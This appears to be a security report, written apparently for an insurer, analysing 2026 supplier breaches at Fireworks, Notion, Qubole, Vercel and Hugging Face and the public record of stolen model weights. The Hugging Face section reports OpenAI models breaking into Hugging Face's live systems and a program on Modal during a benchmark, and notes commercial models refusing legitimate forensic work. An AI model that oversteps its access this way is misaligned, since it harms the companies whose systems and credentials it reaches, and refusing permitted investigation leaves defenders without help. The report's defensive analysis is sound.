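| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2 | Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data. Notion found only artificial test data in it |
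| November 3 | Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks |
| November 4 | Notion deleted all its data at Fireworks |
| November 6 | Fireworks warned that intruders might also have accessed customer data |
| November 8 | Fireworks confirmed the final set of affected data, and Notion found chat transcripts in it |
| November 9 | Notion contacted the affected customers |

Notion doesn't specify which of the two breaches exposed the chats. If it was the second breach, Fireworks sent its first warning 9 days after detecting the intrusion and its warning about customer data 13 days after. If it was the first breach, the delays were 27 and 31 days.

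Notion disconnected within hours, but the data had already been stolen. Only Fireworks could have shortened the delay before November 2. Between November 2 and 6, Notion depended on Fireworks' description of the stolen files, which at first included only the harmless ones. A list of every file the intruder could have reached would have been more useful to Notion than a list of those that Fireworks had confirmed as stolen.

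Deleting the data on November 4 was sensible protection against another intrusion, but Notion might have needed it two days later to work out what the intruders had taken. Fireworks was still able to supply the affected data on November 8. A company in this position should save an encrypted copy in its own systems before deleting data.

The chats should not have been at Fireworks. Notion says that Fireworks had promised by contract not to retain its data, but that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used" (quoted in KIberblick). According to 杨, Fireworks says that its model-running service keeps no data by default and that it has no evidence of leaked prompts or answers. Both statements could be true if Notion's sorting jobs used a different part of the service, but neither company has confirmed this.

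A platform's promise to delete data doesn't restrict access to that data, and a customer can't enforce the promise from outside. The insurer can test it by sending the platform an invented claim, then requesting everything stored under the insurer's account a week later. This test won't reveal copies that customers can't see, so the contract should also let an auditor look for them.

Notion's own choices reduced the harm. Fewer than 1% of its workspaces were affected, and most of the stolen chats had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. The text of a chat may still identify its author, and Notion advised affected customers to replace any password or key that someone had pasted into a chat.

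### Suppliers with standing access

Thieves also stole credentials from suppliers other than Fireworks. In *Black October*, Read and McCarthy list nine AI developer platforms that disclosed security incidents that month, and later added three more reports. They found no single flaw behind these incidents, but the intruders typically looked for stored keys, especially those that gave access to AI models. One of the platforms, Zeabur, is closing because of its breach.

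The insurer's arrangement for scanned invoices resembles one involved in another case from the same month. Customers of Qubole, a data-processing company, had created roles in their cloud accounts that Qubole's account could use. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes how an intruder with credentials from Qubole's account used these roles between October 14 and 26 to read files and collect more credentials.

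An external ID stops other tenants from misusing the insurer's role, but it gives little protection against an intruder inside the supplier, who may be able to look up each customer's ID and include it in the request. The insurer therefore also needs to limit what the role can read and which networks can use it. In the Qubole case, the security company Sentra noticed suspicious activity at several of its customers and recognized the common source. A single customer would have found it much harder to identify that source.

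On April 19, 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, disclosed a breach that had begun at a supplier of an AI tool. Its customers had to respond before they knew whether the intruders had taken anything of theirs. AI Stats, a small customer, reported in its *Security Notice* (2026) that within two days it had replaced its internal credentials, revoked the old ones and checked the programs that handle keys. It had no evidence that anyone had accessed its users' data.

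AI Stats asked its customers to replace the API keys they managed, rather than replacing the keys itself. This is often the right choice, because replacing a customer's key without warning would break the customer's programs. But some customers won't act, so the company could set a date when the old keys will stop working, and move the date up if it finds signs of misuse.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

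Over a weekend in July 2026, OpenAI's models got into part of Hugging Face's live systems while working on a benchmark test, as Fortune (2026) reported later that month. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the intrusion reached a limited set of internal datasets, which it did not name, and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, but at the time it was still checking whether the breach had affected partners' or customers' data.

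Hugging Face first saw signs of a break-in when its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, connected several signals that together suggested one. The company then fixed the weakness that had let the intruder in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials known to be affected. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution and put stricter limits on what could run on its systems.

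Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests a weakness in its original response. The company doesn't say how long the July alert went unanswered, but an intruder that is active over a weekend gains a lot if the security team is off work.

To reconstruct the intrusion, Hugging Face had AI models analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. It estimates that this took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because their safeguards didn't distinguish investigators from attackers, so Hugging Face switched to an openly available model running on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from going to another company, which is a good reason for the insurer to have a similar arrangement ready.

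The same OpenAI models breached a program running on Modal Labs, a cloud platform for AI work. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Fortune (2026) that the security gap was in a customer's code, not in Modal's own systems. Modal has an interest in saying so, but the explanation fits the usual arrangement, in which customers secure the programs they install on rented machines. A platform can still help by warning customers when a program accepts requests from strangers.

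### Comparing the cases

The following comparison is based on the companies' published accounts. The second and third columns are judgments, because several companies could have prevented some of these losses.

| Case | Failed check | Owner | Loss | First sign | Time to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks, first breach | Internal credentials worked for an outsider | Fireworks | Customers' secrets, billing details | Misuse of internal credentials | Unknown; found October 6 |
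| Fireworks, second breach | Development machines led to customer data | Fireworks, after a failure at its cloud provider | More customer data | Fireworks' own detection | Same day |
| Uber | Supplier's credentials worked for an outsider | Fireworks and Uber | Licence data of over 149,000 people | Notice from Fireworks | 2 days |
| Cursor | Shared records contained credentials | Cursor | Session records, source code, support messages | Cursor's own monitoring | Not published |
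| Notion | Supplier kept data it had promised not to keep | Fireworks | Chats from under 1% of workspaces | Notice from Fireworks | At least 9 days |
| Qubole's customers | Roles trusted the supplier's whole account | The customers and Qubole | Files and credentials | Similar activity at several companies | Up to 12 days |
| Hugging Face | A weakness in its data-processing systems | Hugging Face | Internal datasets and service credentials | AI-assisted monitoring | A few days at most |
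| Stolen model key | The key worked from any network | The customer | About 800,000 model requests | A test request from a new network | More than 5 days until someone disabled it |

Detection was sometimes quick, but warnings were slower. Fireworks noticed the second intrusion on the day it happened, yet Notion heard nothing until November. The insurer's contract should therefore require a warning within 24 hours of a suspected breach, even if the supplier can't yet confirm that the insurer's data is involved. It should also require the supplier to keep a current list of the insurer's credentials and files, because a supplier without one will spend the first days after a breach compiling it.

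Such a rule will produce some false warnings. For each one, the insurer must replace a few keys and perhaps pause the fraud model for an afternoon. That disruption is reasonable if the insurer has practised the response. A company that has never disconnected a supplier may discover during a breach that its claims system won't start without that supplier.

Most of these cases got worse because of what a stolen credential gave access to. Uber and Cursor had no control over how Fireworks stored their keys, but they did control which networks could use the keys and what data the keys gave access to.

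### The public record of stolen weights

None of these disclosures confirms the theft of a leading developer's unreleased weights. The closest is the loss of "incomplete model weights" from a limited number of customers' accounts at Fireworks, which hasn't publicly identified the models. "Incomplete" could mean part of a weights file, which may be useless to a thief, or a complete file from an unfinished training run, which could be a working model.

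An earlier case shows that model weights can leak without anyone breaking into the developer's systems. In January 2024, Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee at one of its early customers had leaked a version of a Mistral model. The employee's company had permission to hold the file. Mensch described the model as old, so the leak doesn't show whether anyone has stolen a developer's best unreleased model.

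The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened, because the theft of model weights is unusually easy to keep secret. Victims of LLMjacking are billed for the thief's usage, and companies that lose driver's licence data generally have to notify the people affected, which is how the details of Uber's breach became public. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place and can run the copy on private machines, so the usage never appears on the developer's bill. If the thief used a valid credential, the log may show only another permitted read. A developer that notices the theft has commercial reasons to stay silent unless a law or contract requires disclosure, and a government that stole the weights would have no reason to announce it.

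The disclosed cases can't show how often authorization fails either. Companies rarely publish the attacks that their permissions stopped, so the failures can't be compared with the total number of attacks. Almost all the accounts come from the companies involved or from firms that sell security services, and early versions can change, as Fireworks' did within a month. The cluster of cases in October may partly reflect greater attention, since companies that read about one breach tend to search their own logs. The cases are more useful for tracing how an intruder moves from one credential to the next than for estimating the insurer's risk of theft.
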